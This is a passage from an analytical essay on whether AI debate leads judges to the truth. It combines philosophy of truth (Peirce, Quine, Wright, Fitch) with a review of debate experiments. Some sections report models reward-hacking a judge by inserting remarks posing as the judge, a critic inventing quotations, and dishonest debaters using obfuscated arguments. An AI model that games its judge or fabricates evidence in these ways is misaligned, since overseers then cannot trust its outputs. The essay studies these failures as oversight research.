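If only ten pieces of evidence exist, the first judge ends up almost certain and the second ends up undecided. A third judge who started at odds of 1 to 2,000 would finish at about 1 to 2 and reject the answer. All of these opinions are final, and none contains a mistake in reasoning. If ten more pieces turned up, the first two judges would agree for practical purposes. Unlimited argument removes their disagreement only if it brings in more evidence, which it can't do once the debaters have stated all the evidence that exists.

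The judge who starts at zero stays at zero, since zero multiplied by anything is zero. The definition could exclude such judges on the grounds that nobody should rule out an answer completely. It would still include a judge who starts at one in a trillion, who would need about forty pieces of evidence to reach even odds.

Irving and colleagues worry about a practical version of this. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so Bob may be unable to talk the judge out of a falsehood the judge already believes. Their suggestions include taking a majority vote among randomly chosen judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, and improving the instructions. But a majority vote will reject the answer if most people start at odds of 1 to 2,000.

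Judges can also reach different verdicts without disagreeing. In the experiment described in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges had an incentive to pick the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct. The paper points out that an AI system answering the public has no such writer to defer to. It has to resolve an ambiguous question from the user's situation, values and reasons for asking, and debaters might need to gather this information before they commit to an answer. Unlimited argument can therefore settle on different answers for two travellers who each ask "Where should I go on vacation?", and both answers can be correct because "I" refers to a different person each time. The disagreements that Irving and Askell expect to survive reflection are harder to reconcile, because they include cases where one person calls an action good and another calls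 the same action bad.

### When the debaters choose the evidence

So far the judge has simply received the evidence. In a debate, each side picks what to show. Suppose a laboratory has run thirty tests for a contaminant in a well. Each test comes out positive two times in three if the contaminant is there, and one time in three if it isn't, so a positive result doubles the odds and a negative result halves them. Twenty tests were positive and ten were negative. A judge who starts at even odds and sees all thirty results reaches

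2²⁰ : 2¹⁰ = 1,024 : 1.

Now Alice argues that the well is contaminated and Bob argues that it isn't, with one test result per statement. Alice shows positives and Bob shows negatives, which cancel out, so after ten statements each the judge is back at even odds. Then Bob runs out of negatives. After fifteen statements each the odds are 32 : 1, and after twenty they are 1,024 : 1. The limit verdict is the same as if the judge had seen everything at once, but the judge can't tell who is right for the first half of the debate. A judge who knew that there were thirty tests could work it out sooner, because when Bob failed to produce an eleventh negative, all the remaining results would have to be positive.

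Without Bob, the judge could get the answer badly wrong. Alice could show ten positive results and convince a naive judge that the odds were 1,024 : 1 in her favour, even if the other twenty results were negative and the full record favoured Bob by 1,024 : 1. A judge who knows that she picked them learns only that at least ten of the thirty tests were positive. That is almost certain if the well is contaminated, but it would also happen about 57 per cent of the time if the well were clean, so this judge's odds should rise to less than 2 : 1.

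When the evidence is finite and the debaters reveal all of it, order doesn't affect the final odds, because multiplication gives the same product in any order. Order can matter in a shorter debate. Kovařík and Carey compare the judge's final belief when the debater who wants it high speaks first and when that debater speaks second. The belief is at least as high in the second case, because the second speaker has an advantage, and the debaters' optimal answers are exactly those between the two values. The gap closes once the debate is long enough for either side to reveal everything relevant.

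With endless evidence, what the judge finally accepts may depend on the rules for taking turns as well as on the facts and the judge. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an infinite list of facts that get steadily weaker. The first fact on each list doubles the odds in its owner's favour, the second multiplies them by 2^(1/2), the third by 2^(1/3), and so on. If the two sides alternate, each of Bob's facts cancels one of Alice's and the odds approach 1 : 1. If Alice makes two statements for every one of Bob's, the odds approach about 1.6 : 1 in her favour, and if she makes ten, they approach about 4.9 : 1. Under all three rules, every fact is eventually stated, and the judge takes each at face value and multiplies correctly. Bernhard Riemann proved in the nineteenth century that the terms of certain infinite sums can be rearranged to give any total. Few real questions may have evidence like this.

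### Quine's objection and Peirce's sampling

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine objected that "nearer" makes sense for numbers but not for theories, and that Peirce's limit might not be unique. He thought that even if people had all the observations anyone will ever make, many different theories might fit them equally well, with none better or simpler than the rest.

Quine's complaint about "nearer" doesn't apply to the limit verdict, which requires only that the judge keep giving the same answer, such as "Bali". Peirce does need a reply, and his defenders have offered several besides the one about new predictions. Legg reports Robert Almeder's proposal that the thing approaching a limit is the probability that a statement is correct, which tends to 1. Misak concedes more to Quine. She accepts that inquiry can go wrong for generations, but argues that Peirce needs people only to reach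 a consensus, not to approach it steadily. *Quine and the Limit Assumption in Peirce's Theory of Truth* claims that Quine's own theory of knowledge contains what is needed to define "nearer" for theories.

Liszka (2019), in *Peirce's convergence theory of truth redux*, thinks these disputes mostly miss what Peirce had in mind. Peirce refused to assign probabilities to hypotheses, which would rule out Almeder's proposal. On Liszka's reading, it is a method of testing that approximates to the truth, and the model for it is sampling. If someone draws beans at random from a sack, the share of white beans in the sample tends towards the share in the sack as more are drawn. With a hundred beans the two shares will usually be within ten percentage points of each other, and with ten thousand, within one. This is the law of large numbers, and Peirce thought all reasoning that goes beyond what is already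 known works the same way, by judging a whole from a part.

Sampling resolves the complaint about "nearer" for questions with numerical answers, but it does less to show that inquiry would settle on a single answer. Two theories that predict the same observations will pass and fail the same tests, however many tests anyone runs. Peirce could reply that, by his pragmatic maxim, two theories with all the same practical consequences don't really differ. That seems right for two wordings of one theory, but it is harder to accept when one theory refers to particles that the other says don't exist.

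Liszka also cites the sociologist Robert Merton, who found that scientists working independently have very often made the same discovery, as Newton and Leibniz did with the calculus. This supports Peirce's hope that different lines of inquiry lead to the same answer, although scientists of one period share much of their training, and a list of shared discoveries leaves out the questions on which people never agreed. Developers could look for similar evidence by running debates on one question with separately trained debaters and different judges. Agreement would be weaker evidence if all the debaters had learned from much the same text.

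The law of large numbers also requires a random sample, and debaters don't choose their evidence at random. If Alice picks the beans, the sample can be all white no matter how many she picks. One remedy is to let the debaters argue over how to draw the sample and have somebody else draw it. Another, for data that already exist, is to adapt the method used to count primes, so that the opponent can trace a false average to a single item.

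Even honest sampling may not lead to a settled verdict. As a fair coin is tossed for ever, the share of heads approaches one half, but the lead keeps passing between heads and tails. A judge who must say which side the coin favours, based on the tosses so far, will keep changing their mind. If the judge may also answer "neither, to within one percentage point", the verdict eventually settles. Whether the verdict settles can therefore depend on which answers the rules allow.

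### Warrant without a final state

Crispin Wright, a British philosopher, offered an alternative that does without an end of inquiry. He calls a statement superassertible if somebody can have a warrant for it (good enough reason to assert it) that would survive any amount of further scrutiny and new information. Let W(s) mean that the information in state s warrants the statement. The statement is superassertible if

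∃s ∀s′ ⊇ s W(s′),

where s′ ranges over every state that contains the information in s and possibly more. No state has to contain all the information there is. It is enough to reach a position that no further discovery would undermine.

The formula looks much like the one for the limit verdict, but a superassertible statement has to last through every continuation of the argument rather than one particular continuation. When Alice and Bob have endless lists of weakening facts, the judge may settle on an answer, but neither answer is superassertible, because each side always has enough unused facts to reverse the odds. Wright's notion therefore deals with the worry that the answer depends on the order in which the facts are presented.

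The other difference is that superassertibility concerns warrant, while the limit verdict concerns what the judge accepts. The judge who starts at zero has a stable verdict with no warrant. In the halting case, the judge says by default that a program never halts. For any fixed set of axioms, some programs run for ever but can't be proved to do so from those axioms. If only such a proof counts as warrant, the default verdict on these programs is permanent and true, but not superassertible. Replacing acceptance with lasting warrant would give a better definition of a correct answer in debate, but it would require deciding what counts as a good reason before the judge rules, which is the difficulty Wellmer raised for Habermas.

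### Admitting ignorance

When even unlimited argument would not settle a question, an honest debater would naturally say so. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward this answer, but only if the debater can defend it, since otherwise a debater could win every debate by claiming ignorance. In the vacation debate, Alice might claim that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To beat her, Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets.

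They also describe a more exact version, in which the question is who wins a long game and the debate can last only 100 moves. Alice says that the game will go on too long to resolve. The debaters then play it, and Bob tries to win quickly while Alice tries to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her claim. Otherwise, she has justified it.

Alice shows only that 100 moves aren't enough to tell who wins, and she might still lose on move 101. The game has a definite winner, so on the acceptance definition the correct answer is the name of that winner. "We can't tell in 100 moves" is only a truth about the debate, though it may still be the best answer available to give a user.

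The claim that *no* amount of argument would settle a question is much harder to establish. A judge who never settles still seems to have settled whenever the verdict holds for a while, until it changes again. One can show from Putnam's theorem that no computable rule correctly determines in every case whether the verdicts settle, even if the rule may change its answer finitely often and can inspect the program that generates the verdicts. If the last speaker always wins, a debater who admits ignorance will lose to whoever speaks next.

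The acceptance definition also faces a logical difficulty when a question has no limit verdict. It then seems true that the question has no settled answer. But if the judge also wavers over that claim, the claim isn't correct by the definition either. Anyone who insists that it is true anyway has accepted a truth that doesn't depend on what the judge would accept.

Admitting ignorance works better when judges disagree because they started from different beliefs. Instead of saying whether the answer is true, a debater could say that the evidence multiplies the odds by 1,024. The judge who started at even odds and the judge who started at 1 to 1,000 can both accept that, even though the first ends up convinced and the second undecided. This helps only if they agree on how strong each piece of evidence is, and in moral disputes people often disagree about that too.

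In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell allow debates to end in ties. They expect ties to be common between strong honest debaters, because a debater who disagrees with a true statement would lose. They accept that admitting uncertainty isn't always enough, since a driver whose brakes fail has to swerve one way or the other immediately. But they think there is usually a safe fallback for questions of long-term safety, which is to do nothing and gather more information. This is plausible for a new and possibly catastrophic project, but less so for the hospital with scarce kidneys, where waiting for the argument to settle means some patients go without.

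Irving and colleagues also note that debaters can admit ignorance too often or too rarely, and that a developer can detect only the first problem. If debaters pleaded ignorance about nearly everything, the developer would soon see that the system was useless. But if a debater confidently answered a question that nobody can settle, and the opponent couldn't convince the judge that nobody can settle it, the developer couldn't distinguish the result from any other win.

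## What experiments with short debates show about argument and truth

Nobody can run an unlimited debate, so no experiment has observed the verdict one would reach. Researchers can measure how often short debates lead judges to the right answer on questions whose answers the researchers already know. Because these experiments rely on an answer key, their results bear on whether a verdict is good evidence that an answer is correct, but not on whether a judge's acceptance makes it correct.

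A judge who picks between two answers would be right half the time by guessing, and may already know the answer. Most studies therefore compare debate with the judge's unaided opinion, or with consultancy, in which a single speaker argues unopposed for one answer.

### Training a model to win

The closest test of debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one model's verdicts supply the reward for training another. Reward hacking means learning to exploit the judge's mistakes.

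In the debate version, the model writes a solution as Alice and a short critique of it as Bob. The judge reads both and decides eight times whether Alice's final answer is correct. If the judge sides with Alice six times out of eight, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. In the version without debate, the judge reads only Alice's solution. A third version rewards Alice according to the answer key, which shows roughly what training could achieve with a perfect judge.

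| What determines Alice's reward | Best accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| The judge, after reading Alice alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| The judge, after reading Alice and Bob | 74.7% | Accuracy roughly holds |
| The answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy roughly holds |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the weak judge and the answer key. That is only two percentage points, from a few training runs, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the last column. On real questions a developer has no answer key and can't see when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps its gains is more useful than one that must be stopped at the right moment.

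Without Bob, the judge's approval kept rising while Alice's accuracy fell. Alice learned to insert remarks written as if they came from the judge or Bob. Less than a third of the way through training, she was doing this in about 90 per cent of her answers. Kenton and colleagues also trained on a fifth of the problems and found that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. They suggest that a judge may have the same weaknesses whatever the problem, while mathematical skills are more specific to each problem. If so, falsehoods have an advantage that the marketplace's defenders didn't consider, because the same trick can make many different errors persuasive.

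Bob's criticism limited Alice's tricks, but it was often misleading itself. One version of his instructions told him to be an "honest broker" and to confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled over the wording of the problems. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie. They compare him to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty. After training, the developer keeps only Alice's first answer, so Bob's honesty matters only as far as it affects hers. The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that rivalry can replace sincerity, but only for the answers that survive the debate, not for the arguments made during it.

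This success depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques, which in the main runs could be at most 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary experiments without a limit, he wrote at length, won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will hack the judge unless the rules restrict them. The collapse in accuracy is a problem for the view that more argument brings a judge closer to the truth. However, only Bob wrote the extra words, and Alice had no chance to reply.

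A reply did help a less capable judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to under fifty words. When Alice could answer Bob's critique, this judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge was without a reply. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice answered with capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge's responses seemed to focus more on the mathematics than they had without the reply.

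Of two further results, one supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie and the other weakens it. In the first experiment, Alice was instructed to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction with or without Bob, and her best accuracy was about what it would have been otherwise. Solving the problem seems to have been an easier way to win than defending a mistake, at least until she learned to hack the judge. In the second, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train Bob alone. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. A debater can therefore identify the right answer and still struggle to convince a judge, perhaps in this case because the judge was inconsistent or resistant to changing its verdict.

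These results all concern mathematics problems with a definite final answer. A judge can redo a step in mathematics but often has no comparable check for a research plan or an essay, where Kenton and colleagues expect plausible falsehoods to be harder to catch.

### People who start out wrong

Human judges bring their own beliefs to a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment in which half the participants started with false beliefs. They asked 507 people about scientific and technological developments that few of them knew much about. For example, someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed is likely to think that an accident in 2000 involved a test flight, when it involved a commercial one. After giving an opinion, most participants read a debate between two copies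 of Claude Opus 4.5, which argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each.

Among people who judged alone and answered the question under debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent (38 of 92 people) before the debate to 57.6 per cent (53 of 92) after it. With consultancy, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be chance. The improvement with debate is statistically significant, but the final score is less impressive, since 92 people tossing coins would do at least that well about one time in eleven. Debate seems to have undone the participants' false beliefs without making them reliable judges.

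Judges who were more confident were right somewhat more often. When Carro and colleagues combined these judges with others who had read debates before a group discussion, 61 per cent were right overall. Only about a quarter of the judges put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, and 75 per cent of those were right. A developer could use confident verdicts for training and discard the rest, but would then learn nothing about the questions people find hardest.

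*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19. People judged the claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser, even when they already held strong beliefs. Disagreement seems to unsettle fixed beliefs, as Peirce would have expected, and to have done so here within a few minutes. Neither study shows how long the effect lasts.

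Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. When they combined separate verdicts by vote, weighting each by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Group discussion did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before judges discussed the debate for three to ten minutes and 62.2 per cent afterwards.

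AI judges did worse when they were required to agree. Panels of three copies of one model scored 49.0 per cent without a consensus requirement and 44.0 per cent with one. Carro and colleagues also studied panels of seven that didn't have to agree. When all seven judges were copies of one model, those in the minority abandoned a correct view about twice as often as a mistaken one (16.5 against 8.6 per cent). In panels that mixed different models and personas, they abandoned a mistaken view more often (27.8 against 11.1 per cent). The harm from forced consensus fits Habermas's view that agreement should rest on the better argument, not on a requirement to agree. The results from mixed panels also seem to support his condition that nobody with a relevant contribution should be missing, although Carro and colleagues call these results preliminary.

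### Evidence the judge can't see

In the earliest experiments, people judged short debates about difficult reading questions, and the debates did not help them. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) got a better result with longer exchanges and skilled human debaters, many of them from a university debating team. The debaters had read a science fiction story that the judge had not, and they could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy. When GPT-4 debated instead of humans, the difference disappeared.

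The judges' mistakes suggest that better debaters would widen the gap between debate and consultancy. In 46 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52 per cent of the consultancies they got wrong, the consultant had hidden the relevant evidence. More skill should reduce oversights by debaters but increase the mistakes caused by consultants hiding evidence.

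This design also gives "unlimited argument" an unusually concrete meaning. If the debate went on long enough, the debaters could quote the entire story, and the judge would know as much as they did. The researchers wanted to know what shorter debates could achieve, so they gave judges a small penalty for each extra round. They used only questions that every test reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, so the answer key matched what fully informed readers accepted. The experiment therefore couldn't have distinguished the acceptance definition from the test reading. Someone who holds either view can take the 84 per cent as a measure of how close a short debate comes to the standard.

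Later studies replaced the people with models. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, Khan and colleagues found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that selecting debaters for persuasiveness helped further. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first clear gain from training models to debate, after an earlier attempt had failed. Both studies kept the story hidden from the judge. An earlier Google DeepMind study, *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), included tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

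So some of the effect that seemed to come from argument came from quotations. The quotations were the judge's only contact with the facts, and served the same purpose as the pixels in the debate about the picture of the sky.

Argument can still help when nothing is hidden from the judge, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found with programming and logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said.

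In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without testing it. Reviewers of a sample of correct verdicts from one judge, gpt-oss-20B, found that it had checked the answer itself in 67 to 82 per cent of them when there was no critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent when there was one. A judge that skips this check treats a checkable claim like the unrevealed coin, as something it can only take on trust.

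Rebuttals made no measurable difference in any pairing, and a single critique produced nearly all of the effect. Kenton and colleagues found otherwise with their weakened judge, but they measured a rebuttal's effect over the course of training, when the critic had had time to learn to bluff.

### Whether debate makes weak judges worse

Irving and Askell suggested in 2019 that debate may improve the verdicts of judges above some threshold of ability and worsen the verdicts of judges below it. With judges below the threshold, debaters would do better by exploiting them than by informing them.

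Carro and colleagues ran something close to a test by showing the same debates to several AI judges. The table gives the accuracy of the judges without planted false beliefs.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
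| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. Gemma, a small model, went from being right most of the time to guessing, as the hypothesis predicts for a weak judge. Two other small models also got worse, though not significantly. But GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 apparently got worse, although they started at almost the same accuracy. The human judges also improved, despite starting far lower than any of these models. This is less surprising because their low starting scores reflected false beliefs, and someone who knows little about aircraft can still be good at weighing an argument.

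Other results conflict in the same way. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) conclude in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate helps when the judge is above a threshold of capability. Their paper on the five pairings reports that the critic's advantage over the judge predicted where debate would help, but the judge's raw ability did not. The 2024 Google DeepMind study found that debate could lower accuracy both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when it was the same model. This suggests that debate helps in a middle range, where the judge needs help but is capable enough to use it.

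None of these studies settles the matter, because the judges in each differed in more than ability. A proper test would keep the questions fixed, vary only the judge's skill, and train the debaters against each judge in turn. The training matters because the debaters in Carro and colleagues' study were models that had not been trained to win, and a judge who copes with an untrained debater may fall below the threshold once the debater has had thousands of attempts to find that judge's weaknesses.

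### A flaw that nobody can find

Even a careful judge and an honest, capable debater can lose to an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes debates between people about physics questions in which the dishonest side could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find.

Suppose Alice defends a false total with a thousand-line calculation that has exactly one wrong line. Bob knows the total is wrong because he has an expert's feel for such problems, but he doesn't know which line is wrong. If he picks one at random, he has a one in a thousand chance of finding the error. If the judge checks ten lines at random, there is a 99 per cent chance that all ten are correct. Now suppose the calculation has no errors and Bob is lying when he insists there is one. The judge checks ten lines and finds them all correct. The two cases look almost the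 same to the judge, so finding ten correct lines should multiply the odds in Alice's favour by only about 1.01.

In the debate about counting primes, Bob could use unlimited computing power to find which half of the range Alice had miscounted. Barnes and Christiano give an example where debaters lack that power, using a 617-digit number. Mathematicians can prove that the number has factors, but nobody knows what they are. A dishonest debater says that it has no factor below some value X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest opponent couldn't say which without making substantial progress toward finding the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long, since the opponent could explain that factoring is known to be hard. They could not find a similar way to expose the trick in the physics debates.

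In their recipe for an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater then defends that claim the same way, and so on. Before long, the debater is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to derive almost anything. Questioning the debater won't help, because the debater needn't know which assumptions are false.

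A judge can't distrust arguments just for being long, because honest ones are long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about physics and had about thirty steps in each before they were halfway through. An expert may see the answer at once by using concepts that took years to learn, and still need hundreds of steps to justify it to a layperson. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the same point about AI systems, whose reasoning may be short in the form they use but far too long to write out in steps that a person could judge.

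A judge with enough time could check all thousand lines, so obfuscation weakens only the claim that a short debate is evidence of the limit verdict. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people should trust an argument only if it is short enough to check for flaws, or robust enough that a few wouldn't overturn it.

### Estimating doubt instead of locating it

According to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the difficulty is computational because a dishonest debater can, with little computation, force an honest opponent to solve a much harder problem. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes the rules so that the opponent no longer has to solve that problem. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses one of his estimates and says whether it is too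 high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

In the example of the thousand lines, Bob can now say that each line has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right. If the lines are independent, the chance that they are all right is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so Alice hasn't established her total. To win, she would have to name a line on which Bob's estimate is clearly wrong. But she doesn't know where the error is either, and any line she picks will almost certainly turn out to be fine, as Bob said. Bob has expressed a doubt about the whole argument without having to say where it fails.

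The same move works against an honest Alice whose thousand lines are all correct. Bob again says 99.9 per cent for each, and the judge can hardly tell 99.9 per cent from 100. The protocol protects the judge from a false conclusion at the risk of rejecting a true one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that a correct answer has a *stable* argument, one in which small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't much change the probability of the conclusion. Under that assumption, an honest debater can win without far more computing power than the opponent.

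A long calculation isn't stable, because one wrong line makes the total wrong. The case for contamination in a well is stable if it rests on a thousand separate tests, about two thirds of them positive, because doubting each result slightly wouldn't change the conclusion. Peirce would call the calculation a chain and the case for contamination a cable. Ordinary debate seems to favour chains, while prover-estimator debate needs cables. It isn't known how many important truths can be supported by cables. Many mathematical arguments are chains, although a second, independent proof can make a result less fragile.

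The theory also assumes that training finds the strategies it describes. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first full trial of the protocol with trained language models, using questions about long texts where they could check the answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but the debates still did not work as intended.

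## Truths that no argument can reach

Obfuscated arguments are a problem only for judges who are short of time. Some facts seem impossible to check however much time the judge has, because the evidence is gone or nobody can show it to the judge. These facts are a harder test for the acceptance definition, since even unlimited argument would not lead the judge to them.

### Lost books and forgotten sneezes

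Peirce raises the problem himself near the end of *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*. He asks whether the lost books of the ancients, forgotten details of history and other "buried secrets" really exist if reality is what investigators would finally agree on and no investigation would ever recover them.

In *Of Hopes and Hinges*, Klemick takes up Misak's example of the number of times Winston Churchill sneezed in 1945. That number must have been either even or odd, but presumably nobody counted, and no evidence survives that would let anyone work it out. If truth is what inquiry would settle on, then neither "even" nor "odd" seems to be true.

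Hookway (2004), in *Truth, Reality, and Convergence*, describes a related complaint. On Peirce's theory, whether an inch of rain fell on the morning of the Battle of Hastings seems to depend on what evidence will turn up in future, whereas we would expect it to depend on the weather in southern England in 1066.

Peirce's first reply was that nobody can know that a question can never be answered. He gave the composition of the stars as an example, and asked who could say what science would discover if it went on for a million or a billion years. He called it "unphilosophical" to suppose that a meaningful question would remain unanswered if investigation went far enough.

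The stars are a good warning against giving up early, but their light was still arriving for somebody to analyse. Churchill's sneezes left nothing comparable. Klemick also points out that Peirce needs more than an open mind about each lost fact. If every truth is discoverable, then inquiry would have to recover *all* of them. Suppose there are a million lost facts and, very generously, that each has an independent 99.999 per cent chance of recovery. The chance of recovering them all is

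0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045,

or about one in 22,000.

### Hoping that a question has an answer

Peirce later relied on the hope that a question has an answer one could find, since there is no point in investigating it otherwise. Similarly, a whist player with three cards left may have to assume that the other cards lie in the one way that would let her win, and a general who must capture a position or see his country ruined has to plan as if he can capture it. Neither has evidence for the assumption, but it is reasonable to act on it because they can't succeed otherwise. Peirce did not treat the need for an assumption as evidence that it is true. He remarked that needing $500 in the bank to cover cheques he had written had never affected his balance.

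This hope covers only the question somebody is investigating, so Peirce doesn't have to claim that inquiry would discover how many times Churchill sneezed. In a passage from 1905 that Klemick quotes, he says that a question has "no true answer" if opinion on it would never settle. He also rejected the general rule that either a statement or its negation is true, which he considered an unjustified leap from people's hopes about particular questions. On this version of his view, there are no truths about buried secrets for inquiry to miss.

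Hookway avoids that conclusion by reading Peirce as explaining what people commit themselves to when they call a claim true. Someone who asserts that the number of sneezes was even should expect inquiry to confirm it. Nobody has reason to expect that, so nobody should assert the claim, but it may still be true. Misak's elucidation also allows this, because if surviving inquiry is a symptom of truth, a claim can be true without showing that symptom.

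Klemick replies that this isn't what Peirce wrote. Besides the passage from 1905, he quotes one from 1885 in which Peirce calls an unknowable reality "nonsense". Klemick himself finds such a theory of truth implausible, and argues that Peirce's account of hope makes it unnecessary. If people must inquire to act rationally, they have a good reason to inquire whether or not inquiry could reach every truth. Pragmatists disagree about how to answer the general charge that they tie truth too closely to what people can find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on their theories describes replies that range from accepting the charge to insisting that pragmatism is a form of realism.

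Klemick's argument applies fairly directly to AI debate. A developer can train systems on a question in the hope that the debates will settle it, without believing that the outcome they would reach is what makes an answer true.

### The coin, the picture and the mole

Nobody has the evidence about Churchill's sneezes any more. In Irving and colleagues' example of an unrevealed coin flip, both debaters have seen the result, but the judge can't check what either of them says. Training doesn't help, because if the judge leans even slightly towards heads, both debaters will learn to say heads every time, and with a fair coin they will be right about half the time.

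Irving and colleagues' experiments with images suggest that a debate may need little checkable evidence. In one experiment, two debating programs saw a handwritten digit, while the judge, also a program, saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. When the judge saw six pixels picked at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. When the debaters committed to their answers first and then chose the six pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9 per cent of the images.

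Irving and colleagues also designed a game for people, in which the debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog. The debaters can say anything to the judge, but each may reveal only one pixel per game. Suppose Alice says a certain spot is the green of the cat's eye. If it isn't green, Bob can reveal a pixel there and win. If he doesn't, he has in effect admitted she is right about the colour. Irving and colleagues tried the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie. The threat of revealing one pixel can keep debaters honest through a long conversation, but the debaters in the coin case have no such threat.

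The rules about what debaters may reveal also matter. In the digit game, they could reveal only pixels that were part of a stroke, and the judge was particularly easy to convince that a 5 was an 8. Irving and colleagues think this rule was probably to blame, because it stopped an honest debater from refuting "8" by revealing a blank spot where an 8 has a stroke. A developer could fix this by changing the rule, and could fix the coin problem by letting the judge look at the coin, but no rule change could recover the lost facts about Churchill's sneezes.

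In other cases, the debaters know the answer but can't make an argument for it that the judge can follow. Such cases may be rarer than they seem. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The dispute might narrow to one inference about "functors", a kind of mapping between mathematical structures. The judge can check an inference of the following form without knowing what a functor is: the blick is the dax of the wug, there is only one wug, and it has only one dax, so there is only one blick.

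A harder case would be two debaters that have learned from millions of photographs to tell dangerous moles from harmless ones, but can't say what they look for. They could cite their record, say 97 per cent correct on moles that doctors later tested. But if both have that record and disagree about a new mole, the judge can't tell from the record which of them is reporting what it sees and which is only trying to win. A developer might do better to call a sincere witness, by asking a copy that gains nothing from the verdict.

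The judge might also learn to recognise the moles by studying enough labelled photographs. "Unlimited argument" could then reach the answer only if the phrase includes this kind of training. If it does, the acceptance definition no longer relies only on argument, just as it would not if it allowed new experiments.

### Fitch's proof

Nobody knows how many times Churchill sneezed, but somebody could have counted. In 1963, the American logician Frederic Fitch published a proof that if there are truths nobody ever knows, there are also truths nobody *could* know. The idea came from an anonymous referee in 1945, whom the philosophers Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno later identified as the logician Alonzo Church. Their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002), lists Peirce's theory among those that the proof arguably threatens.

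Let Kp mean that somebody at some time knows that p, and let ◇ mean "it is possible that". The principle under attack is that people could know every truth:

∀p (p → ◇Kp).

Suppose that the number of Churchill's sneezes was in fact even, and let p be the statement that it was.

1. **p ∧ ¬Kp.** The number was even, and nobody ever knows that it was. This is the assumption that there is an unknown truth.
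2. **◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp).** If people could know every truth, somebody could know this one.
3. **K(p ∧ ¬Kp).** Suppose that somebody does know it.
4. **Kp ∧ K¬Kp.** Someone who knows two things together knows each of them.
5. **Kp ∧ ¬Kp.** Nobody can know a falsehood. So if somebody knows that nobody ever knows p, then nobody ever does.
6. **¬◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp).** Step 5 is a contradiction, and it follows from step 3 by logic and the nature of knowledge alone. So what step 3 supposes is impossible.
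7. **¬∃p (p ∧ ¬Kp).** Steps 2 and 6 contradict each other. If people could know every truth, the assumption in step 1 must be false, and the same goes for any other example. There are no unknown truths.
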